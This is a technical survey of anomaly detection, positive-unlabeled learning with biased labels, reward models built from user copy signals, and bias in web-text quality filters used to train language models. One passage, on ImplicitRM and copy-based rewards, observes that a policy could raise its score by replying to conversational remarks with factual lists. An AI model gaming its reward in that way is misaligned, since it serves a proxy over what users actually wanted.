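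Some methods try to avoid the problem by learning a representation in which the exemplars follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard normal. Le Lan and Dinh prove that this isn't enough either. With two or more dimensions, some continuous, invertible map exchanges the densities of any two chosen items while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The map first makes the distribution uniform. It then rotates a small disk centered midway between the two items, by half a turn at their distance from the center and by less and less toward the edge, so the items swap places. Finally, it undoes the first step. The rotation preserves area, so the distribution stays uniform until that last step restores its original form.

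Choosing a coordinate implicitly chooses a comparison distribution. Ranking nozzles by the density of their flow rate means ranking them by the likelihood ratio against a pool where all flow rates are equally common. In terms of the radius, that pool has density 4r³, so it consists mostly of wide nozzles, and the likelihood ratio is 2r/(4r³) = 1/(2r²). The inspector who uses the radius implicitly compares the nozzles with a pool where all radii are equally common. If all three inspectors used the same real pool, the factor |f′(x)| would cancel out of the ratio, just as the split into length bands did, and they would get the same ranking. But someone has to specify that pool, which amounts to guessing what the anomalies will look like.

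Ordinary coordinates are not neutral, though the rotating disk is contrived and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose features to defeat a detector. Pixel values, for example, depend on how engineers designed the camera, and manufacturers tuned film and sensors to a reference portrait known as the Shirley card. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about 1 in 1,000 is white, and 1 in 10,000 is a particular dark gray. (The formula they print gives white a much smaller share, but the densities they describe require 1 in 1,001.) The black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much color space as the white ones, so black and white have equal densities. A density score therefore flags only the dark gray pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones.

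It is less clear whether this explains the house numbers' high scores. Other researchers assume that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If so, a perfect model would give the house numbers a density of zero, and their high scores must be estimation errors. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption because even slight random noise would make the two distributions overlap. The theorems show that better density estimates alone can't guarantee a good detector, but they don't establish why those particular models failed.

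### Learned representations as prior knowledge

The usual reply is that a score only has to work in one representation, where distance tracks what people care about. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, reports that the best AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from around 0.65 to nearly 0.99 in five years, mostly because of better representations. One simple method scored each new image by its distance from the two nearest exemplars in the embedding of a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It outperformed the best specialized methods of its time.

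This is strong evidence that prior knowledge can solve the problem in practice. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of test, since telling cats from trucks is close to what ImageNet networks are trained to do. But Hoshen notes that the method also worked well on aerial and scientific images, which ImageNet doesn't contain.

Hoshen also argues that no single representation can serve every task. Suppose the normal items are ordinary birds and the anomalies are birds with very long beaks. A representation that omits beak length will miss the anomalies, but one that includes every attribute will make them harder to detect by adding irrelevant variation. In a simplified model with Gaussian distributions, the detector's sensitivity (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) falls as 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes.

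A score that adds up squared deviations shows why. If each of the d attributes has variance 1, the normal items' scores have a standard deviation of √(2d). A beak 3 standard deviations too long adds 9 to the average score, which is 4.5 standard deviations of the score with 2 attributes but only 0.45 with 200.

Hoshen therefore recommends choosing attributes for each task, such as object type, speed and human pose for security video. That fits Le Lan and Dinh's conclusion, because the people who choose the attributes add knowledge, missing from the exemplars, about which anomalies are likely.

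### Shortcuts in trained detectors

A high AUC doesn't show that a detector responds to the intended feature. Kauffmann and colleagues tested for this problem in a kernel density estimator, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) and a deep one-class network. For each image, they traced the anomaly score back to individual pixels and measured how well the resulting heatmap matched a map of the true defect. They subtracted this match from the AUC and called the result the "Clever Hans score", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's gestures. A score near 1 means that the detector identifies anomalies very well but its heatmaps barely match the true defects.

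The table shows one product for each detector, from a set of industrial photographs.

| Detector | Product and true defect | Where the heatmap pointed | AUC | Clever Hans score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density | Wood with small holes | The stripes of the grain | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle with a large contamination at the center | Fine details near the rim | 0.95 | 0.69 |
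| Deep one-class | Zipper with an opening | The edge between fabric and background | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The density estimator responds to any departure from the average image, so it picks up the grain of the wood. The autoencoder could reconstruct the contamination more easily than some normal details of the bottle. The deep network's features compress some kinds of variation, so anomalies of those kinds barely change its output. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore attribute these problems to the structure of the detectors, not to accidental correlations in the data. Averaging the three detectors' standardized scores gave a lower AUC than the deep network alone, but also a lower Clever Hans score.

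These scores probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a blurry heatmap matches a small defect poorly even when centered on it. The deep network also relied on data other than normal images. It started from features learned on labeled photographs, and the researchers tuned one of its settings on a validation set that included some anomalies.

Liznerski and colleagues built a version of Deep SVDD that outputs a heatmap. In their best-known test, ImageNet pictures were the normal items and horse images from a standard collection were the anomalies. About a fifth of the horse images have a watermark in the lower left corner, and in some of these the heatmap was brightest there. It also highlighted bars and fences, which often appear with horses. The detector was contrasting two sets of images, so it gave weight to whatever was more common in one than in the other, just as length gained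 weight from the comparison pool. The test therefore doesn't show that a detector given only horses would learn to approve watermarks. The evidence is also limited to a handful of heatmaps, with no measure of how often the detector highlighted these features.

Another of their models is closer to learning from approved examples. Its normal class was acorns, contrasted with a large collection of other images. It tended to treat green and brown areas as normal and other colors, such as the red of a barn or the white of snow, as anomalous. It used more than color, since it flagged a green caterpillar and accepted an acorn on a red background.

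### The make-up of the normal set

When the approved examples are medical scans of healthy people, a scan can differ from most of them because the patient is old or female rather than ill. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues tested this in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (2024). They trained autoencoders on chest X-rays labeled as showing no disease, drawn from three large public collections. For sex, age and race in turn, they varied one group's share of the training images from 0% to 100% while keeping the total constant, and repeated each experiment ten times.

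The performance measure was a variant of the AUC that combines, at each threshold, the detection rate for all patients with the false alarm rate for one group, so a group scores badly if its healthy members often look abnormal. Each group's score rose roughly linearly with its share of the normal set, with an average correlation of 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. Going from no women to only women raised the women's score by about 0.09, and the same change for men raised theirs by about 0.05.

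Training on equal shares of images from men and women did not produce equal performance. In one collection, the score was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Equalizing performance between the sexes required a normal set that was 70% female in one collection and 80% female in another. In the third, the fairest set contained no men. Race could be tested in only one collection, where equal shares of Black and white patients left no significant performance gap between them.

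Density scoring may be one reason gaps can remain when the shares are equal. If one group's healthy scans vary twice as much as another's on each of ten independent measurements, they spread over 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the volume, and their typical density is lower by that factor, while doubling the group's share of the exemplars only doubles its density. Meissen and colleagues likewise suspect that some groups are harder for these models to represent, though errors in the disease labels could also contribute to the gaps.

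Detectors trained on brain scans show a similar pattern. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six detectors on nearly 3,000 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. When tested on other healthy people, all six raised more false alarms for older people than for younger ones, and more for men than for women. More than half of the training scans came from projects on young adults and childhood development, which may explain part of the age effect, but the study didn't test this by varying the mix of scans. The most accurate detectors were among the least biased. Most of the detectors had almost the same accuracy when trained on only 3% of the scans, so collecting more similar scans would probably not help much.

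Two other studies found that differences between groups remained. *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), which did not use medical images, reports that balancing the training set made Deep SVDD and an autoencoder only slightly fairer in most cases. The models usually still failed a common standard that requires one group's rate to be at least 80% of the other's. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) describes a heart diagnosis system with differences of less than 2 percentage points between the sexes. The system cleared more than 90% of healthy patients aged 10 to 90, but only 78% of those under 10 and 85% of those over 90.

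Part of the problem is that all patients share one threshold. When Meissen and colleagues computed an ordinary AUC within each group, a group's result no longer improved when it made up more of the normal set. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), a study of 117 chest X-ray models that was not specifically about one-class detectors, also finds that group differences arise at the shared threshold. Frotscher and colleagues suggest setting thresholds by demographic group. Meissen and colleagues object that hospitals often don't know which group a scan belongs to, and that combining characteristics multiplies the number of thresholds. Two sexes, three age bands and four racial groups would need 24 thresholds, each estimated from a small sample.

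## Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

Density scores depend on an assumed comparison distribution, whereas positive-unlabeled learning uses a real pool of unlabeled examples. A classifier trained to distinguish a random sample of good items from this pool can rank items correctly. Many applications also need a cutoff, which requires estimating how likely each item is to be good. The standard methods can do this when every good item is equally likely to be labeled. If some good items are more likely to be labeled than others, the estimates reflect the labelers' habits as well as the items' quality.

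### One sample or two

Let y = 1 if an item is truly good and y = 0 if it is bad. Let s = 1 if someone labeled it as good, and s = 0 otherwise. Only good items get labels, so s = 1 implies y = 1, but an item with s = 0 may be good or bad.

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) distinguishes two ways such data arise. In the one-sample scheme, people label some of the good items in a single set, as when users click on some of the ads that interest them. In the two-sample scheme, the exemplars and the pool come from separate sources. For example, researchers who want to predict socioeconomic status from health records might take exemplars from clinics in wealthy neighborhoods and a pool from clinics chosen at random.

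The difference affects the class prior α, the share of good items in the pool. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are good and users copy 300 of the good ones. In the one-sample scheme, 300 of the 700 remaining answers are good, or 43%. A separately drawn pool would still be 60% good.

### From labeled to good

The simplest approach is to treat every unlabeled item as bad and train a classifier to predict s. An ideal classifier of this kind outputs p(s=1|x), the probability that an item with features x has a label. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to convert this into the probability that the item is good. Since only good items get labels,

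p(s=1|x) = p(y=1|x) · p(s=1|x, y=1).

If every good item has the same chance c of getting a label, the last factor is c, and

p(y=1|x) = p(s=1|x)/c.

Dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so a system that only ranks items can skip this step. But skipping it lowers the cutoff for classifying an item as good. If people label a fifth of the good items, the ideal classifier's output never exceeds 0.2, and an item is more likely good than bad once the output passes 0.1.

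Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over labeled items that it did not train on. On artificial data with 500 good and 1,000 bad points, where a fifth of the good points had labels, they got 0.193. However, their derivation assumes that p(y=1|x) = 1 for every labeled item, meaning its features alone show that it is good. Suppose instead that 80% of the items with certain features are good, and people label half of the good ones. The classifier gives all of these items 0.40, so the estimate of c is 0.40 instead of 0.50. The corrected probability that each item is good is then 0.40/0.40 = 1 instead of 0.80.

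### A risk estimate without bad examples

Other methods build the correction into training. A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, called its loss, and the *risk* is the average loss over all items. R_P⁺ is the average loss on good items when "good" counts as the right answer, and R_N⁻ is the average loss on bad items when "bad" does. The risk is αR_P⁺ + (1 − α)R_N⁻.

There are no labeled bad items from which to estimate R_N⁻, but the pool is a mixture of good and bad. If "bad" counts as the right answer for everything in the pool, the average loss is

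R_U⁻ = αR_P⁻ + (1 − α)R_N⁻,

where R_P⁻ is the loss on good items counted, wrongly, as bad. Solving for the last term and substituting it gives

risk = αR_P⁺ + R_U⁻ − αR_P⁻.

The exemplars and the pool are enough to estimate all three terms, and the estimate is unbiased if the exemplars are a fair sample. It can be more reliable than an estimate that uses labeled bad items instead of the pool. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof that, for models that are not too flexible, its error bound is tighter when α/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − α)/√n_N, where n_P, n_U and n_N are the numbers of exemplars, pool items and labeled bad items. With α = 0.5, 100 exemplars and a pool of 59,900, the left side is 0.054. With 50 labeled bad items, the right side is 0.071, so using the pool gives the tighter bound.

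The difference R_U⁻ − αR_P⁻ estimates the loss on bad items, and the estimate can be negative even though the true loss can't. A network with enough parameters can make it negative by memorizing which good items are exemplars and which are in the pool.

Suppose α = 0.5 and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A network that labels the memorized exemplars good and everything else bad has R_P⁺ = 0, R_P⁻ = 1 and R_U⁻ = 0, so its estimated risk is −0.5. A perfect classifier has the same R_P⁺ and R_P⁻ but R_U⁻ = 0.5, so its estimated risk is 0. Training therefore favors the memorizing network, even though that network rejects every good item it has not memorized. With an unbounded loss, the estimated risk can become arbitrarily negative.

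Kiryo and colleagues replace the estimate with

αR_P⁺ + max(0, R_U⁻ − αR_P⁻).

Both classifiers now score 0, so memorizing brings no advantage. It also brings no penalty, so when the difference falls below zero on a batch of data, the training algorithm adjusts the network to push the difference back up.

They tested this by training networks to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. With the unbiased estimate, the training risk fell below zero, and the network did worse on new digits than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The network trained with the maximum did better than both. The maximum makes the risk estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

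### Why the data do not determine the class prior

Both formulas require α. An item may lack a label because it is bad or because nobody labeled it, so a small number of labels could mean that α is low or that few of the good items were labeled. Suppose 80% of a fair sample of good answers are long, and half the pool is long. If α = 0.25, then 40% of the bad answers are long. If α = 0.5, the figure is 20%, and if α = 0.625, it is zero. Every value up to 0.625 fits the data perfectly, while a higher value would require a negative number of long bad answers.

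Bekker and Davis list four assumptions, each of which is enough to determine α. The strongest is that good and bad items never have the same features. A weaker one requires only that every item be good in some region defined by the values of certain features. The next, weaker still, allows any function to define that region. The weakest, *irreducibility*, is that the distribution of bad items is not a mixture that includes the distribution of good ones. Under any of these assumptions, the true α is the largest value that fits the data, which is 0.625 here. If some long answers are bad, this overestimates α.

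If the labeled positives are a fair sample of all positives, an error in estimating α, the proportion of positives in the population, moves the cutoff but doesn't change the ideal ranking, because p(y=1|x) is α times the likelihood ratio p(x|y=1)/p(x). Biased labeling is more serious because it changes the ranking.

### When people label some good items more often

The *propensity* e(x) is the probability that a good item with features x gets a label. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, adapted the idea from research on cause and effect. In general,

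p(s=1|x) = e(x) · p(y=1|x).

*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives the matching formula for the exemplars, p_ex(x) = (e(x)/c) · p_good(x), where c is now the average propensity of the good items. The likelihood ratio is therefore off by a factor of e(x)/c, so anything that makes people more likely to pick an item raises its score, just as quality does.

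Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers to factual questions and 1,000 in open conversation, and 80% of each are good. Users copy 50% of the good factual answers but only 5% of the good conversational ones. That makes 400 and 40 copies, or observed rates of 0.40 and 0.04. A system that learns to predict copying scores factual answers ten times as high, although both kinds are equally likely to be good. Elkan and Noto's correction, which divides these rates by the average propensity, doesn't help. The average is 440/1,600 = 0.275, so the corrected "probabilities" are 1.45 and 0.145.

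When training compares several answers to the same question, a bonus that depended only on the question would do little harm, because every answer would receive it. But a policy can change the style of its answers, so if the score rewards a factual style, the policy could score higher by replying to a remark about a bad day with a list of facts.

The mistake is undetectable from the copying data because the data depend only on the product of propensity and quality. Every account in the table predicts the same copying rates, 0.40 and 0.04.

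| Account | Share good, factual | Share good, conversation | Share of good copied, factual | Share of good copied, conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true values | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Users copy every good answer | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Users copy both kinds equally often | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Every answer is good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Quality and propensity are equal | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
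| Conversation is better | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, construct an infinite family of such accounts. For any whole number N above 1, they set p(y=1|x) to the labeling rate raised to the power 1/N, and e(x) to the same rate raised to (N − 1)/N. Setting N = 2 gives the fifth row. With more copies of the same kind, we could measure the two rates more precisely, but we could not rule out any row.

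### Selected completely at random

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming that the propensity is constant, which Elkan and Noto call the "selected completely at random" assumption. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, still describe it as standard. But the assumption is often false. Bekker and colleagues note that a medical record lists a disease only if the patient saw a doctor, which depends on the patient's socioeconomic status and the severity of the symptoms. They propose a weaker assumption, "selected at random", under which the propensity may depend on the item's recorded features. Despite its name, this assumption allows for the bias in the copying example.

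Bekker and colleagues correct for the propensities when they are known. They count each copied answer with propensity e as 1/e good answers, which include the copied one and 1/e − 1 uncopied ones. The uncopied ones are among the unlabeled items, which the method otherwise counts as bad, so they subtract 1/e − 1 from the count of bad answers. For conversation, this gives the correct counts of 40 × 20 = 800 good answers and 960 − 40 × 19 = 200 bad ones.

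The correction is fragile when propensities are small. If someone estimates the 5% as 2.5%, the 40 copies stand for 1,600 good answers, although there are only 1,000 answers in all. An estimate of 10% gives 400. The bias is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where e is the true propensity and ê is the estimate, so an estimate that is half the true value produces twice as much bias as one that is double it. *PUe* (2026) adds a training penalty to prevent a degenerate result in which estimated propensities are close to 1 for labeled items and close to 0 for unlabeled ones.

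### Testing for biased labels

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a test of whether the propensity is constant. If it is, the labeled items have the same distribution of features as all the good items. Since nobody knows which unlabeled items are good, the test estimates the set of good items. It trains a classifier to predict labels, then adds the highest-scoring unlabeled items to the labeled ones until the set is as large as the class prior implies. It then labels members of this set at random many times and checks whether the items that were actually labeled differ from the whole set more than the randomly labeled ones do. In experiments, the test detected several kinds of bias.

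The guess can also hide a bias. Suppose the only recorded feature in the copying example is the type of question. With the correct class prior of 0.8, the test assembles 1,600 supposedly good answers: all 1,000 factual ones and 600 conversational ones. That set is 62.5% factual, compared with 91% of the copies, so the test indicates a bias.

In practice, someone has to estimate the class prior first. If they assume a fair sample and take the largest value that fits, they get 0.55. The set assembled for the test then has 1,000 factual and 100 conversational answers. It is 91% factual, the same as the copies, so the test finds no bias. The estimate and the test both reproduce the third row of the table. Teisseyre and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the class prior under biased labeling requires its own assumptions.

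They consider a missed bias potentially more harmful than a false alarm, but a false alarm can also lower accuracy and slow training. On CIFAR-10 images with fair labels, a method that assumed a constant propensity was 81% accurate, while one that allowed for bias was 72% accurate and took about five times as long to train.

### Assumptions that separate quality from selection

Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on fewer features than quality does. Suppose copying depends only on the type of question, while quality also depends on whether the answer is on topic. The propensity is then constant within each type, so a method for fair labels will work on each type separately. If all on-topic conversational answers are good and users copy 5% of them, the propensity for conversation is 0.05. Users copy 4% of all conversational answers, so 0.04/0.05 = 80% of those answers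 are good.

Treating each group separately soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups. Bekker and colleagues therefore alternate between fitting a model of quality and fitting a simpler model of propensity. Someone still has to decide which features may affect propensity. If length affects both copying and quality, for example, the method fails to separate propensity from quality.

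Gerych and colleagues offer two alternative assumptions. One is that an item's features fully determine whether it is good. The rate at which a good item is labeled is then its propensity, however irregular the pattern of labeling. This assumption suits questions such as whether a photograph contains a dog, but it suits judgments of answers less well because two users may reasonably disagree about the same answer.

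The other assumption is that people are more likely to label clearer cases, so that e(x) = k · p(y=1|x). The labeling rate is then k · p(y=1|x)², and if some items are certain to be good, k is the highest labeling rate in the data. In the copying example k = 0.40, so the estimated shares of good answers are √(0.40/0.40) = 1 and √(0.04/0.40) = 0.32. This reduces the tenfold preference for factual answers to about threefold. Some preference remains because users' copying doesn't depend on quality in the way the assumption requires.

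Each method generally estimated propensities best when its assumption held, and using the wrong method could cause many more errors. On a set of census records where clearer cases got more labels, classifiers trained with the first method's propensities misclassified 75% of people, compared with 25% for the second. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* avoids estimating propensities, but it also relies on an assumption about how people label. A few hundred direct ratings of randomly chosen answers would show that conversation and factual answers are equally good, but these methods exist largely to avoid collecting such ratings.

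### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues, who described how rarely users copy text from conversations, address both missing labels and uneven inclination to act with ImplicitRM. This method, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trains a reward model on copies and similar signals. It divides answers into four hidden groups, based on whether the user liked the answer and was inclined to act. Only answers that meet both conditions produce a copy.

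One network estimates Ŷ, the probability that the user likes the answer, and another estimates T̂, the probability that the user acts. A copied answer certainly belongs to the liked-and-acted group. For an uncopied answer, the probability that the user liked it but did not act is

Ŷ(1 − T̂)/(1 − ŶT̂).

With the true values for conversation this is 0.8 × 0.95/0.96 = 0.79, so about four in five uncopied conversational answers are good. Let w be the probability that the user liked the answer, which is 1 for a copied answer and the expression above for an uncopied one. The preference network minimizes the average of

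−w · log Ŷ − (1 − w) · log(1 − Ŷ).

The propensity network minimizes the same kind of loss, weighted by the probability that the user acted. After each update, the method recomputes the weights. Apart from a small smoothing term, w is the weight that Bekker and colleagues use when they alternate between their two models.

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss with full labels if the group probabilities are correct. But computing them correctly requires knowing the true preference and propensity, so the theorem assumes the separation that the method is supposed to achieve.

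The objective does not provide that separation. The two networks have the same structure and receive the same embedding of the question and answer, and only the product ŶT̂ affects the predicted copying rate. Swapping the two networks only swaps their losses. If the networks are flexible enough, training can stop at any row of the table, again apart from the smoothing term. For instance, if Ŷ = 1 for every answer, then w is also always 1 and the preference loss is zero. Bekker and colleagues warned that a risk computed with these weights is zero for a classifier that labels everything positive. They also gave their propensity model fewer features, which ImplicitRM does not do.

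Wang and colleagues simulated feedback using three data sets with explicit ratings, splitting the answers at the median rating into good and bad. They hid most of this information from the reward model and tested whether it could predict the true labels of other answers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each model explained.

| Data set and rating | Unlabeled answers treated as bad | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
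| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback, overall quality | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained using ImplicitRM's scores as rewards gave safe responses to 93% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 84% for a model trained using a reward model that treated unlabeled answers as bad.

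These results show that the method copes well with missing labels. They are weak evidence that it can separate quality from copying habits, because the simulated copies were a fair sample of the good answers. Simulated users acted on every good answer and half of the bad ones, and the researchers then hid or restored signals at random to reach a chosen rate. Bad answers never produce a copy, so only the chance that a good answer is copied matters, and the procedure they describe makes that chance the same for every good answer.

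Wang and colleagues conclude instead that propensities vary, because freezing the propensity network lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.65. But a frozen network may also have the wrong average propensity, which would reduce accuracy even if the true propensity were constant. A stronger test would vary the propensity of good answers by style and check whether the reward model still favored the style that users copy.

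### Tuning and comparing methods without bad examples

Developers normally choose a model's settings by measuring its accuracy on held-out good and bad items. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that many papers on positive-unlabeled learning did this too, even though that kind of learning assumes nobody has labeled any bad items. They compared 17 methods on four data sets of photographs, digits and letters, using two measures that require only exemplars and an unlabeled pool.

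For the first measure, *proxy accuracy*, let t be the share of exemplars that a classifier accepts and q the share of the pool that it rejects. The rejected part of the pool consists of α(1 − t) wrongly rejected good items and the correctly rejected bad ones. Accuracy is αt plus the correctly rejected bad items, so

accuracy = αt + q − α(1 − t) = 2αt + q − α.

Since α is the same for every classifier, the one with the highest 2αt + q is the most accurate. The second measure, *proxy AUC*, treats the whole pool as bad. An exemplar outranks a good pool item half the time, so proxy AUC equals α/2 + (1 − α) · AUC. It rises with the true AUC, and developers can use it without knowing α.

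No method was best on every data set and measure, and some early ones were still competitive. Part of the apparent progress in earlier papers came from unfair comparisons. Many methods are designed for a separately drawn pool, but researchers had tested them in the one-sample scheme, where labeling removes good items from the pool. Putting the exemplars back into the pool during training largely fixed this. On two versions of a CIFAR-10 task, it raised the accuracy of the unbiased risk method from 80% to 86% and from 66% to 77%. The non-negative version improved from 82% to 86% and from 74% to 78%.

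Tuning made an even larger difference for some methods. On the first CIFAR-10 task, Holistic-PU was 82% accurate when the researchers chose its settings using true labels, but only 50%, the level of chance, when they used proxy accuracy. VPU was 85% accurate when they used proxy accuracy and 66% when they used proxy AUC, which does not depend on where the cutoff is set.

In both of the benchmark's sampling schemes, every good item is equally likely to be labeled, so the results don't show which methods can handle biased labeling. The two proxy measures also stop working when labels are biased. Suppose a score in the copying example ranks every factual answer above every conversational one. Its true AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, but its proxy AUC is 0.70 because 91% of the copied answers are factual, compared with half of the pool. A score that ranks answers perfectly by quality has a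 proxy AUC of only 0.8/2 + 0.2 = 0.60, so a developer who tuned by proxy AUC would choose the score that is unrelated to quality.

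## Text quality filters trained on curated writing

Companies that train language models on web text use positive-unlabeled learning. The unlabeled pool is a crawl of billions of pages, and the approved examples come from writing that engineers trust, such as Wikipedia. These examples are not a fair sample of good writing. An encyclopedia contains hardly any recipes, jokes or personal letters, even good ones, so the labels are biased much as they were when users copied mostly factual answers.

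### From curated set to filtered crawl

*Classifier-based quality filtering* embeds documents, trains a classifier on them and keeps the highest-scoring part of the crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues embed each document as 384 numbers and train a logistic regression on equal samples of curated writing and crawled text. They then score part of the crawl to find the cutoff that keeps the fraction they want.

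The filter for GPT-3 used word features instead of a learned embedding. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its curated set consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in popular posts. The filter kept a page with score s if a random number from a Pareto distribution exceeded 1 − s, so there was no fixed cutoff. With the setting the engineers chose, the probability of keeping a page works out to (2 − s)⁻⁹, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. *The Pile* (2021) describes a similar filter that would keep about 6% of crawled pages at this setting.

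Google filtered web pages for PaLM and GLaM with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. *GLaM* (2021) explains that random sampling lets in some low-scoring pages to counter systematic biases in the classifier. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Under GPT-3's rule, a page scoring 0.9 is still more than 200 times as likely to be kept as one scoring 0.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing training sets and a widely used filtered corpus called DCLM. The curated examples used to train the corpus's filter came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The filter keeps the top 10% of pages.

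The DCLM researchers also trained filters to distinguish other curated sets from random web pages. They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on the pages each filter kept, and averaged each model's accuracy over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 41.0 with DCLM's own curated set, 37.5 with an approximation of GPT-3's, and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone. With DCLM's own set, keeping 20% of pages instead of 10% lowered the score to 38.7.

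Some developers now use the whole range of scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts documents into fine-grained quality tiers, which then get different weights in training.

### The school-newspaper audit

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) carried out the first close audit of such a filter. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description, using 240 million words of curated text and 240 million words from the web. It classified new text as curated or web with about 92% accuracy. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers, which share a genre but have writers from very different places.

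Subject and style had large effects on the scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with other features held constant. Articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. These patterns plausibly reflect the professional news that makes up much of the curated set. In a public copy of WebText, 1% of web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most.

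The researchers also matched 968 schools with census and education data. The table gives the change in a school's average score associated with each difference, with the others held constant.

| Difference between schools | Change in average score, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 17 points more adults with a college degree | +1.0 |
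| Median home value twice as high | +1.0 |
| Four times as many students | +1.2 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. A school in an entirely urban county is predicted to score about 12 points higher than one in an entirely rural county if the urban county's share of graduates is 45 points higher and its homes are worth four times as much. Raising an article's score by that amount, from 0.30 to 0.42, increases its chance of surviving GPT-3's filter from about 0.8% to 1.6%.

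The school and neighborhood data explain only 14% of the variation in average scores, and the sample covers only schools that used one website template. Schools with more money may also produce better-edited newspapers, in which case part of the gap would reflect quality. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared the filter with other standards:

- **Factual reliability.** They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).
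- **Examiners' grades.** Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the official grades. The essay question mattered far more. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than those on the question used as a baseline, while essays about traveling in a group scored 2 points lower.
- **Literary prizes.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels. They even scored lower than fan fiction.

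Engineers built the filter to remove spam and boilerplate, and it may do that well. But its scores also determine which legitimate writing is kept, and for that writing the scores depend heavily on subject and genre.

The classifier for PaLM and GLaM shows a similar pattern. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that the classifier gave low scores to code, academic papers and medical research. Books scored high, although they contained more profanity and sexual content than any other kind of text in the study. The curated set included books, so they could score high despite their profanity.

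### African American Language

Filters can also affect which varieties of English a model sees. African American Language, which many Black Americans use, has its own grammatical rules, such as the habitual "be" in "he be driving". *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to look for this variety in 12 public training corpora.

It made up about 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-V2, which has had little filtering, and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. The share was about thirty times lower in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, than in FineWeb as a whole (0.0009% versus 0.03%). However, a filter for educational pages would remove a lot of informal writing in any dialect.

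For a more direct test, the researchers ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on about 235,000 documents in African American Language and an equal number in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their curated sets, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little of the dialect.

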